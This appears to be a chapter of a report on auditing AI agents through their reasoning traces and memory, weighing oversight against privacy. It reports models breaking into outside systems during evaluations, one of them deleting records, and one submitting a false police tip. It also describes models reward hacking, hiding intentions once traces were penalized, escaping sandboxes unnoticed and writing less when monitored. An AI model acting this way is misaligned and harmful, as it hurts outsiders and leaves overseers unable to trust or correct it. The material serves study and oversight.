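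AI companies fear that rivals will collect reasoning traces and train their own models on them, a form of distillation. Even a small set of traces can be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

Thirty snippets are far too few to copy the model from, although even one might reveal something about how OpenAI trained it. Fear of copying justifies limiting how many traces an evaluator may publish or take away, but it is a poor reason to keep an evaluator from reading them on the company's own machines.

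Hidden reasoning also creates a problem for firms that buy their agents. Ana Reyes's employer may hold only a summary of the trace from the run that sent her Tom's letter. If the summary records only that the agent "identified the recipient", it omits the fact that the agent guessed. Ana would have to seek the raw trace from the model's supplier, which may have agreed not to keep it. Before buying an agent, an employer should ask whether the supplier will preserve raw traces and release them to an auditor or a court.

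### Anthropic's search for incidents

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission only in August, because it was gathering transcripts for a review by METR, which had not yet read any of them.

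On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment that described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

Reading the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take people more than 750 working years, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI. An outsider could not check the result with a small random sample. Reading 300 of the transcripts that Claude had cleared and finding nothing would show only that fewer than about 1% contained an incident, which could still mean up to 92,000 of the 9.2 million. Planting transcripts of invented incidents and counting how many the search catches would be more informative. Finding the four known cases again was a small test of this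 kind.

All four incidents began in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's similarly named fictional target, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several unrelated systems. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outsiders after finding no way to abandon its task.

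### What the reasoning added

Every model broke into systems it had no right to enter, but the traces show different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. At one point it reasoned that PyPI's defenses against bots seemed like "the REAL internet", but one step later it was again fairly confident that everything was simulated. The research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica.

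When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer limits on the task should therefore help prevent similar incidents with that model. An investigator with only the tool log would have had less reason to run this test.

Anthropic at first took the models' reasoning traces too literally. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. By then it had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. The trace from the original run clearly contained that judgment for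 about 1% of them.

Anthropic also edited the transcript shortly before the model committed to uploading the package and let it continue from there. When the edits added stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of continuations whose reasoning acknowledged this rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. An overseer who had only the trace might have blamed the attack on an honest mistake, an explanation Anthropic could test because it could rerun the model.

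Rerunning also made one transcript look like weaker evidence of the research model's caution. The model had recognized a real company's name and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic restarted the run from that point many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the attempts.

### What the people affected were told

Anthropic said it had notified "all affected parties" by September 9. It discovered the January incident in August, so that notice came at least six months after the attack. Notifying a company does not by itself inform the users whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded. Those users' details, like Pike's, are in a transcript of a test they had never heard of.

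Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. This is more open than anything OpenAI allowed in August, but full release suits an incident in which the outside parties were mostly security companies' scanners. A transcript containing a bulk download of user data would need heavy masking before publication.

A second group of cases became public on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, or used link shorteners to evade a limit on web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing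 weaknesses in their systems.

Those are good reasons, but the public still has to rely on the company's description. Anthropic called the impact minimal, while Moon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that the agents had "meddled" with the sites. Without more detail, readers can't judge how serious the conduct was. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

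One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the department's site on unsolved murders in July. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", with reason, because a false tip could send detectives after an innocent person, and the department could not guard against that until it knew which submission to discard. For this it needed only the text of the tip and the time of submission, not the model's reasoning. An operator could send those within a day of finding the incident and investigate the cause later.

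The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the test in which another set of incidents occurred and published its own account on August 4. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23, together with an independent report from AISI.

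Both organizations had their own conduct to defend, since AISI had left the internet connected and Anthropic had trained the model. Separate reports on the same incidents let readers compare the two accounts, which a single report approved by Anthropic would not have allowed.

### What an outside investigator would have needed

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an incident into faults in the system, features of the situation and errors in the agent's reasoning. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. The table applies this to the Mythos 5 incident.

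| Kind of cause | In the Mythos 5 incident | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| System | Something in training; Anthropic found no single root cause | Training environments and access to the model |
| Situation | A prompt that ruled out internet access, on a network that had it | The prompt, the tools and the partner's network settings |
| Reasoning | Signs of the real internet taken for parts of a simulation | The complete tool log and trace |

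Some of this was outside Anthropic's systems, because the partner had built the test environment. Anthropic has since set conditions that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. One condition should be that partners keep the settings of each test and give them to an investigator. The firm in the Reyes case would need a similar promise from its agent's vendor.

The investigator also needs access to the model itself. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. The precaution was sensible, but it meant the investigators could read the model's reasons without being able to test them. A company could instead keep such a model in an isolated environment and open it only for approved experiments.

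METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to what an investigator needs. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which can show whether an incident was part of a pattern, one of the questions that OpenAI's terms excluded. It also allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

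Reading more runs exposes more of third parties' private information in an HR manager's mailbox than in a company's test archive. Someone investigating the HR agent could limit this exposure by searching for runs based on the agent's conduct and reading copies with personal details masked.

Reruns are harder to reconcile with masking, because the masked details may have influenced the model. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name in the research model's transcript with an invented one, the model never backed off. In the Reyes run, calling Tom "Person A" and Ana "Person B" is fine for a human reader, but a rerun with those labels would remove the shared surname that probably caused the mistake. For the rerun, the investigator should instead rename them Tom and Ana Silva, and give Pike a different illness.

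## Experiments on private data in reasoning traces and memory

Researchers have tried to measure how much personal data ends up in reasoning traces and stored memory, usually by giving a model the details of an invented person and counting the places where they reappear.

### Personal details in the trace

In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues tested 13 openly available models as personal assistants. Each prompt contained the profile of one of 20 invented people, with 26 details such as age, address, medication and sexual orientation. The prompt then set a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and asked for one of the details. A good assistant would give its user's age to a doctor's office but not to a restaurant. Combining the 20 profiles, 26 details and eight tasks produced 4,160 prompts.

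The researchers told the reasoning models to keep personal details out of their traces too, using placeholders instead. They used another model to pick out personal details in the trace and the answer separately, and checked them against the profile. For example, a model leaked the user's age in its trace but not in its answer if it wrote in the trace that the user was 41 and that a restaurant didn't need to know, then declined to answer.

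The eight reasoning models largely ignored the instruction. Seven used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5%. Real details appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and in roughly half for six of the eight. The researchers also read 100 leaking traces and classed about three-quarters of the leaks as simple repetition, such as writing down a person's age when asked about it.

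An HR agent's rate might be much lower, because every prompt in the experiment asked about a personal detail. "Leak" is a strong word for text that nobody outside the system has read, but the trace score is a fair guide to what disclosure would expose, because an overseer who obtains the traces will read that text.

Green and colleagues also made three models reason for longer by inserting phrases such as "But, wait" whenever a model tried to stop. As they raised the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that correctly withheld information rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of traces containing at least one private detail also rose, by about 12 points. An operator that monitored only its agent's answers would see privacy improving while its stored traces became more sensitive.

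However, reasoning does not reliably make answers safer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) scored only final outputs. Even after three examples of refusing, models trained on written-out reasoning disclosed personal data in about 83% of cases, against 22% for comparable models without that training.

The models in *Leaky Thoughts* date from early 2025 or before, several generations behind the agents companies use now, and none was a closed commercial model. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including two closed ones, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3. They asked the models for 11 kinds of personal data, from names to credit card numbers, that a policy told the models not to repeat. The models revealed the data in 52.3% of trials when asked directly and in 86.3% when the prompt also demanded step-by-step reasoning.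 That reasoning was part of the reply, so the result is weak evidence about the hidden traces that an operator stores. Longer reasoning increased leakage in some models and reduced it in others, which suggests that the pattern Green and colleagues found does not hold for all models.

Newer models may also follow privacy instructions better. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions alone substantially reduced personal data in the traces of the strongest models, with little loss of performance, while weaker models needed further training. This would help Joan Pike, but an instruction to avoid personal details could also stop the model from recording that it was choosing between two people called Reyes. An auditor should therefore ask what the operator tells its agent to leave out of the trace.

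Green and colleagues also tried masking, replacing the personal details in each trace before the model wrote its answer. The proportion of details that were appropriate to share and that the models did disclose fell by about eight percentage points on average. An operator preparing records for an audit can avoid that drop by letting the agent work with real names and masking a copy of the records afterwards.

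### Conclusions that no document contains

Suppose an employee asks an agent to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time with someone listed in the employee's contacts as a recruiter for a competitor. The search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The agent infers that the employee may be looking for another job and says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

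Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*. They also built a benchmark of 1,000 such tasks and have since revised it to cover newer models. In each task, two or more tool results together support a hidden, sensitive conclusion that no single result supports, and the agent can finish the task without stating that conclusion. The agent sees descriptions of six tools, chooses which to use, and receives results that the researchers wrote in advance.

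With reasoning switched off, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The leakage rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five. The leakage rates are high partly because the researchers put a private fragment into every tool result that the task required. The experiment tested what models do with such fragments and did not measure how often an ordinary mailbox contains them.

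The researchers then turned on reasoning for four of the models and scored the traces as well as the answers. On average, the conclusion appeared in 81.4% of answers and 82.4% of traces, but the two kinds of leak did not always occur in the same runs.

| | Conclusion in the answer | Conclusion not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion in the trace** | 2,855 runs | 440 runs |
| **Conclusion not in the trace** | 402 runs | 303 runs |

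The answer was clean in 743 runs, but the trace contained the conclusion in 440 of them (59%). Qiao and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model better at both connecting the fragments and withholding the result. In the expense example, such an agent would work out that the employee might be leaving but send the manager a report only about lunch, much as a discreet human assistant would. If the manager later obtained the trace through an audit, they would learn what the agent had withheld. An operator that checked only outgoing messages would count these 440 runs as safe, although they are the runs in which disclosing the trace would reveal something new.

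The 402 opposite cases are a reason not to rely on a clean trace. The researchers could score only the reasoning text that each provider exposed, which may be incomplete. The conclusion appeared in 67.7% of traces and 80.8% of answers for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 90.4% of traces and 79.3% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The benchmark also treats each conclusion as correct, because the researchers chose it first and wrote the evidence to fit. In practice the conclusion could be wrong, since a real employee might have looked up non-compete clauses for a friend. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which is broad enough to include a wrong guess. It also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but an operator that rewrote a trace would be altering evidence. Attaching a note to the trace would correct the guess without hiding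 that the model had made it.

Withholding the trace would not fully protect the employee either. All the fragments are in the tool log, so an auditor who used AI to read the log could draw the same conclusion. Qiao and colleagues did not measure this, and they list tool logs and stored memory among the records that still need separate tests.

### The price of a useful agent

An operator might hope to avoid the problem by choosing an agent that shares only what each task needs. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this with stored memory. It used 10 invented people, each with an average of 147 personal facts in memory and about 45 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a loan officer. A fact counted as a violation if, in up to five attempts per task, the model revealed it even once where it did not belong.

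GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but it shared only 44% of the facts that the tasks required. Qwen-3 32B shared 58% and had a violation rate of 69.1%. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Part of that rise follows from the definition, because a fact that leaks once is still counted after later tasks. If each task has an independent 1% chance of leaking a given fact, the chance that the fact leaks at least once in 40 tasks is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Leaks accumulate in an archive in the same way, because it preserves each one for later readers.

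*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turned these profiles into 4,410 conversations in which one agent asks another for help. Across seven open models from two families, those that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. Qwen3 4B passed on at least 1.5 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B and leaked at least four times as much. The paper calls the link between capability and leakage "structural".

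The paper's own figures suggest a looser connection. Llama 3.1 70B passed on slightly more of the necessary information than the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B and leaked about a third less. Telling models to respect the context in which people had shared their information cut leakage in six-turn conversations by 43% for the leakiest of three models, but had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The headline claim that leakage can triple as a conversation lengthens also comes from one small model, but for Qwen3 8B, leakage hardly changed between one turn and six.

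All seven models are small or old by current standards, but the trade-off also appears in workplace tests of stronger models. *CI-Work*, a benchmark of office tasks, reports privacy violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases and finds that more useful agents often commit more violations. A firm that buys the most helpful HR agent may therefore end up with more details in its logs that the agent should not have disclosed.

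*Loose Lips* counts only what one agent told another, not what appears in the reasoning traces. This matters for oversight because a message has already reached someone. Showing an auditor a diagnosis that the agent emailed to the wrong department is a smaller additional intrusion than showing the auditor one that never left the trace. To check for such leaks, the auditor needs to know what kind of information went to whom, but rarely needs the information itself.

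### What stored memory gives away

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had obtained their data through GDPR requests. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, reports that ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without the user's authorization. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 95.36%, for 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates. Someone who agrees to let an auditor read their agent's memory may therefore know little about what it contains, and the colleagues and relatives they have mentioned will know even less.

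Memory entries that look harmless on their own can reveal private information when combined. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a program code in another. A third session includes a directory that identifies the code as a counseling program at a named clinic. The three entries link the user to a counseling appointment at that clinic on that date. Nobody could have flagged the first entry as sensitive when the agent stored it, because the other two did not exist yet.

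The researchers built 288 invented cases like this and ran them through six memory systems. They then gave a model an ordinary task, such as writing a short message, that did not require the sensitive fact. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole fact. The disclosure rate was between 5.9% and 13.9%, depending on the memory system. When the model had the complete conversations instead of stored memory, the rate was 22.9%.

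The rates would probably be higher for an overseer, who would be trying to connect the entries. The model that wrote the answers was fairly small and was working on another task, and the researchers had told it not to volunteer private facts. The comparison with complete conversations suggests that an overseer usually learns less from memory than from the conversations themselves. But every memory system produced at least one disclosure that the complete conversations did not, and one system produced 15, so handing over memory instead of the conversations is not always safer.

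An agent's memory can also record a guess about a user as fact. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 traits of one real respondent to a US census survey, including income, citizenship and disability. Each user talked to an agent over 80 sessions, and a model summarized every session. The agent consulted the earlier summaries during the conversation in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The model then inferred the traits from all the summaries, as anyone who obtained them could. By the later sessions, it inferred more traits correctly when the agent had consulted its memory, and the gap generally widened with time.

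The cause was mostly ordinary politeness. The agent would mention something as if it were settled, the user would confirm it or let it pass, and the next summary would record it, even though the researchers had told the model to record only what the user had said. Wrong guesses became entrenched when users did not correct them. Refusing to discuss a subject did not help much either. After a user declined to talk about health insurance, the next inference leaned towards the user having none. In a pilot with only eight real people, the researchers saw a similar increase in what the record revealed.

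The memory entry "A. Reyes: leaving in spring" could have begun in the same way, as a guess by the agent that the HR manager never corrected. An auditor should ask the operator to link each entry to the session and the words it came from. Without that link, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent acted on something a person had told it or on its own earlier guess.

Operators can reduce the amount of private data in memory before anyone demands its disclosure. Kaneko and colleagues told the agent not to state or assume personal traits unless the user raised them. This reduced the number of traits the model could infer to about the level without memory, while keeping most of the improvement in the agent's responses. Removing personal details from the stored summaries worsened the responses much more, because the agent could no longer follow up on what users had told it.

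An outsider may not need a copy of the records to obtain private data from them. Kaneko and colleagues cite several attacks that recover stored memory by questioning an agent. Green and colleagues extracted data from reasoning traces by adding an instruction to the prompt. In about a quarter of cases, they obtained at least one private detail that the same method did not extract from the agent's original instructions. Restricting an auditor to questioning the agent would therefore protect Pike only if somebody also limited the questions or screened the answers.

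### Invented people and real audits

Researchers use invented people because they know every true detail about them, so they can score leaks exactly, and because nobody suffers if a model reveals those details. But the studies only count how often a detail appears in a record or a reply. The harm to a real person, such as losing a job or a friend, depends on who reads the detail and what they do next.

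None of these experiments gave an agent's records to an auditor and tracked what happened. The closest real evidence comes from the court cases, where lawyers read chats and some of those chats became public, but nobody measured how often disclosure in those cases hurt someone.

Most of the studies used language models to decide what counted as a leak, which adds some uncertainty. When Qiao and colleagues checked 30% of their benchmark by hand, people agreed with the automated judgments of task completion and leakage about 90% of the time. That is good enough to distinguish a rate of 89% from one of 70%, but small differences between models may mean little.

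In a more useful experiment for auditors, researchers would plant several mistakes in the records of a realistic but invented firm. One group of auditors would look for the mistakes in the full records and another in masked copies. People who knew the firm's staff would then try to identify the employees in the masked copies. This would show how much evidence each kind of masking destroyed and how much privacy it protected, which none of the leakage rates above can show.

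### Masking what the model inferred

Removing names does not make these records safe. Ahrend and colleagues compared several ways to detect personal data, from simple patterns to a second language model, and none was best for every model. They also counted only direct repetitions, such as a phone number, so a detector could find all of those and still miss a sentence saying that somebody is probably looking for another job. OpenAI had raised a similar worry about redacting the ChatGPT logs.

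A consistent label such as "Person C" also lets a reader connect everything the records contain about that person. Yang and colleagues removed such connections by replacing the names and identifiers that linked records with labels that changed each time, leaving the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% of cases with one memory system, from 15.0% to 1.9% with another, and from 25.6% to 8.7% with the original sessions.

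In an audit of many runs, the operator should therefore keep the same labels for the people whose treatment the auditor is examining, here Tom and Ana. Pike's label could change between runs, for example from "Person C" to "Person K". The auditor would then be less able to piece together a history of her illness, but might also fail to notice that the agent had mishandled her information five times. A neutral person who held the key to the labels could check for repeated mishandling without revealing her name.

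Inferences need a different kind of review. Suppose the trace of the Reyes run included the three lines in this table.

| Line in the trace | With names masked | Copy for Ana's lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| "Joan Pike is having treatment until May, and Ana Reyes is covering." | "Person C is having treatment until May, and Person B is covering." | "Person B is covering a colleague's shifts." |
| "Pike sounds too ill to return, so the cover will end." | "Person C sounds too ill to return, so the cover will end." | "[Guess about a colleague], so the cover will end." |
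| "Ana is probably the Reyes who is leaving." | "Person B is probably the one who is leaving." | The same as with names masked |

Ana could still identify Pike from the middle column, because she knows whose shifts she covers. Masking the diagnosis in Pike's note would also achieve little if the trace repeated it. The guess about Pike in the second line is harder to catch because it appears in no document. A reviewer should therefore check every statement about an outsider against the tool log and, if the log does not support it, mark it as the model's inference.

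The reviewer could not delete everything marked in this way, because the third line is also an inference and is Ana's best evidence. The second line helped to produce it, so her lawyers need to know that the model predicted the cover would end, but not what it guessed about Pike's health.

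## How much reasoning traces reveal, and whether inspection changes them

The line "Ana is probably the Reyes who is leaving" is good evidence only if it reflects how the agent chose the address. But a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice, or leave out the real one. If that happens often, disclosing traces exposes people like Joan Pike while the overseer learns little, and a demand for them becomes hard to justify under either the American or the European test.

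Researchers measure two properties of these records, *monitorability* and *faithfulness*. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reflects what produced the answer. An auditor who searches thousands of runs for faults mainly needs monitorability. Ana already knows that the letter went astray and wants to know why, so she needs faithfulness, which is harder to measure.

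### Two studies from 2025

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model that had learned, during training on programming tasks, to make the tests pass without writing working code. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating from the agent's actions alone and 95% when it could also read the agent's reasoning, largely because the agent often wrote down its plan to cheat.

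If those rates held for the HR agent, and one in 500 of its 12,500 runs a year contained a fault, a monitor that saw only actions would find 15 of the 25 faults, and one that also read the traces would find about 24. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the good runs, a person would also have to read about 125 harmless ones. Reading the traces would therefore catch about nine more faults, but software would have to read 12,500 traces and a person about 150. That seems worth it for an agent that sends dismissal letters, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms. The gain may also be smaller in an office, because an agent that confidently picks the wrong Reyes has no plan to cheat that would show up in its trace.

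Anthropic's study from the same spring, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, was less encouraging. Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. A faithful trace should have mentioned the hint when it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where a shortcut earned the reward. The model took the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings its traces mentioned the shortcut in fewer than 2% of cases.

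The difference probably comes from the tasks. Cheating on a programming exercise takes several steps, and the model needed to write them down to work through them. Following a hint takes almost no work, so the model could do it without writing anything. In both studies, an incriminating line was much better evidence than a clean trace. Ana can fairly rely on the line about her leaving, but the firm could not use a trace with no guess in it to prove that its agent never guessed. Even an explicit line needs checking, as Anthropic found when it took its models' statements about a simulation too literally.

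In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared monitors on a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some tests, they changed a model's input and checked whether a monitor could detect the effect on the model's behavior. In others, the monitor had to identify a step that the task required or a property of the result. Monitors that read only the trace did significantly better than monitors that saw only actions, and monitors with full access did better still. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Green and colleagues had found that longer traces also contain more private details, so the traces most useful to an overseer also tend to reveal the most about outsiders.

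### Models that write less down

In March 2026, OpenAI still found it reassuring that models had poor control over their reasoning traces. When researchers asked models to follow rules about what to write while reasoning, the models mostly failed, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide anything from a monitor.

By the end of the year, newer evidence had undercut that reassurance. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at controlling its trace. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described a similar decline across the models AISI tests before release. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had used 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might weaken in *Loss of Oversight*. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill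 and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties oversight depends on had weakened faster than they expected.

The table combines AISI's results, as given in a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), with system card figures quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*.

| Measure | Earlier models | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
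| Hardest math problem solved with no written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Success at controlling a trace of 750 to 1,250 tokens on request | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempted escapes from the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without alerting a monitor of actions | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

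AISI warned in the system card that its estimate of how much math Astra can do without writing it out might be too high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI tested models by asking them to leave things out of their traces, so it has no data on how often they do so unasked. Even recent models had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. In the sandbox test, the researchers told the models to escape and used a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. It still refused in 64% of runs, and the 45% figure excludes those runs. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%.

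The results still pose a problem for anyone investigating the Reyes letter. Choosing between two employees is far easier than a 40-minute math problem, so a current model could probably do it without writing anything about the choice. Many ordinary office mistakes are quick guesses of this kind. A trace should be more useful for a long task, such as a redundancy plan for a whole department, where the model has to keep track of many steps.

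OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much a model can do without a written trace and how well it can control what it writes. The paper describes these as imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can hide its reasoning may still write it out. Unwritten reasoning improved as base models became better at predicting text, and also with some changes to a model's architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace.

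Lower perplexity is close to what developers mean by a better base model, so no company will give it up to help auditors. The researchers expect traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without a trace, as OpenAI has. Auditors could then estimate which of an agent's tasks are hard enough that its reasoning will appear in the trace.

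*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence probably doesn't explain the whole drop in monitorability. It says the drop was largest in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those on destructive actions and health questions, and larger than earlier trends predicted. But those tasks may also need little written reasoning, as the post partly concedes. Which explanation is right matters to an HR agent's auditor because the agent handles both dismissals and medical notes.

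### How penalizing a trace can hide the fault

Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to train the model, lowering its reward whenever the monitor detected a plan to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this training made the model behave better. After more training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention to do so, and the monitor no longer caught it.

An audit could start the same process without anybody intending it:

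1. An auditor reads a year of traces and criticizes the HR agent for guessing between employees with similar names.
2. The vendor adds a grader to the agent's training, and the grader deducts points whenever a trace contains a guess.
3. Training makes whatever scores well more likely. The agent can avoid the deduction by asking the manager, or by guessing without writing that it is a guess.
4. If guessing silently scores better, the agent learns to do that.
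5. The next auditor finds clean traces, and letters still go to the wrong people.

A hypothetical scoring scheme shows why the fourth step is likely. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task on its own and 0.8 for stopping to ask, because asking takes the manager's time. The grader deducts 0.5 for a guess that appears in the trace.

| What the agent does | Score before the grader | Score with the grader |
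|---|---|---|
| Guesses and writes that it is guessing | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Guesses and writes nothing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Asks the manager | 0.8 | 0.8 |

However large, the deduction never makes asking the best choice. To change the behavior, the vendor has to score it directly, for example by deducting points when the tool log shows that a search returned two employees and the agent sent a letter without asking the manager. Silent guessing would then score 0.5, and asking would score higher. This works only for faults that show up in the agent's actions, and developers are most tempted to grade traces when a fault doesn't show up there.

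### Reading without training

The experiment is evidence against using a trace's content as a training signal, not against reading the trace afterwards. Ana's lawyers cannot change what the model wrote on March 12 by reading it in June. An operator that cites the experiment as a reason to withhold a stored trace is overstating the result.

Inspection can still affect later traces even if the vendor never grades them during training. A vendor might train five versions of its agent, show an auditor the one with the fewest alarming traces and sell that version. This would select for traces that look clean. The pressure is weaker than in Baker's experiment, because choosing among five versions allows far less optimization than thousands of training steps. An auditor could reduce it further by telling the vendor what the agent did ("the agent guessed in 14 runs") without quoting the sentences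 that revealed it.

Developers have also graded traces by accident. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that graders had been able to see the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite its policy against this. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis and adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake. These cases suggest that limited exposure does not ruin a model's traces. They also show that a company's promise not to grade traces is worth checking, which an auditor can do by asking what the graders received as input.

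Telling a model that it is being inspected can change what it writes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it was doing something bad and the prompt mentioned a monitor. It occasionally evaded monitors that read only the trace. 凤凰网 reported that, in tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A firm should therefore keep notices about audits out of its agent's instructions. An auditor can test for the effect by running the same invented tasks with and without such a notice and comparing the traces.

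A public law requiring disclosure would be harder to hide from models, since later ones will train on text that discusses it. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes the reasonable guess that the next generation of models will assume somebody always reads their reasoning.

Some training on traces may even help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. The measure they use is mutual information. If *X* is the prompt, *C* the trace and *Y* the output, it can be written as

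I(*C*; *Y* | *X*) = H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *C*),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If a reader of the prompt alone would consider Tom and Ana equally likely to receive the letter, the uncertainty is one bit. A trace that settles the matter removes it and scores one bit. No monitor takes part, so the model has no particular objection to learn to avoid. The researchers tried this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

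Training of this kind makes a trace a better guide to what the model will do, which helps an auditor looking for faults, but it does not guarantee that the trace contains the reason, which limits its use to Ana. For example, the sentence "I will send it to Ana" predicts the output perfectly but does not explain it. An auditor cannot simply ask for fuller reasoning either, since OpenAI found that prompting Astra could make it less monitorable but not more.

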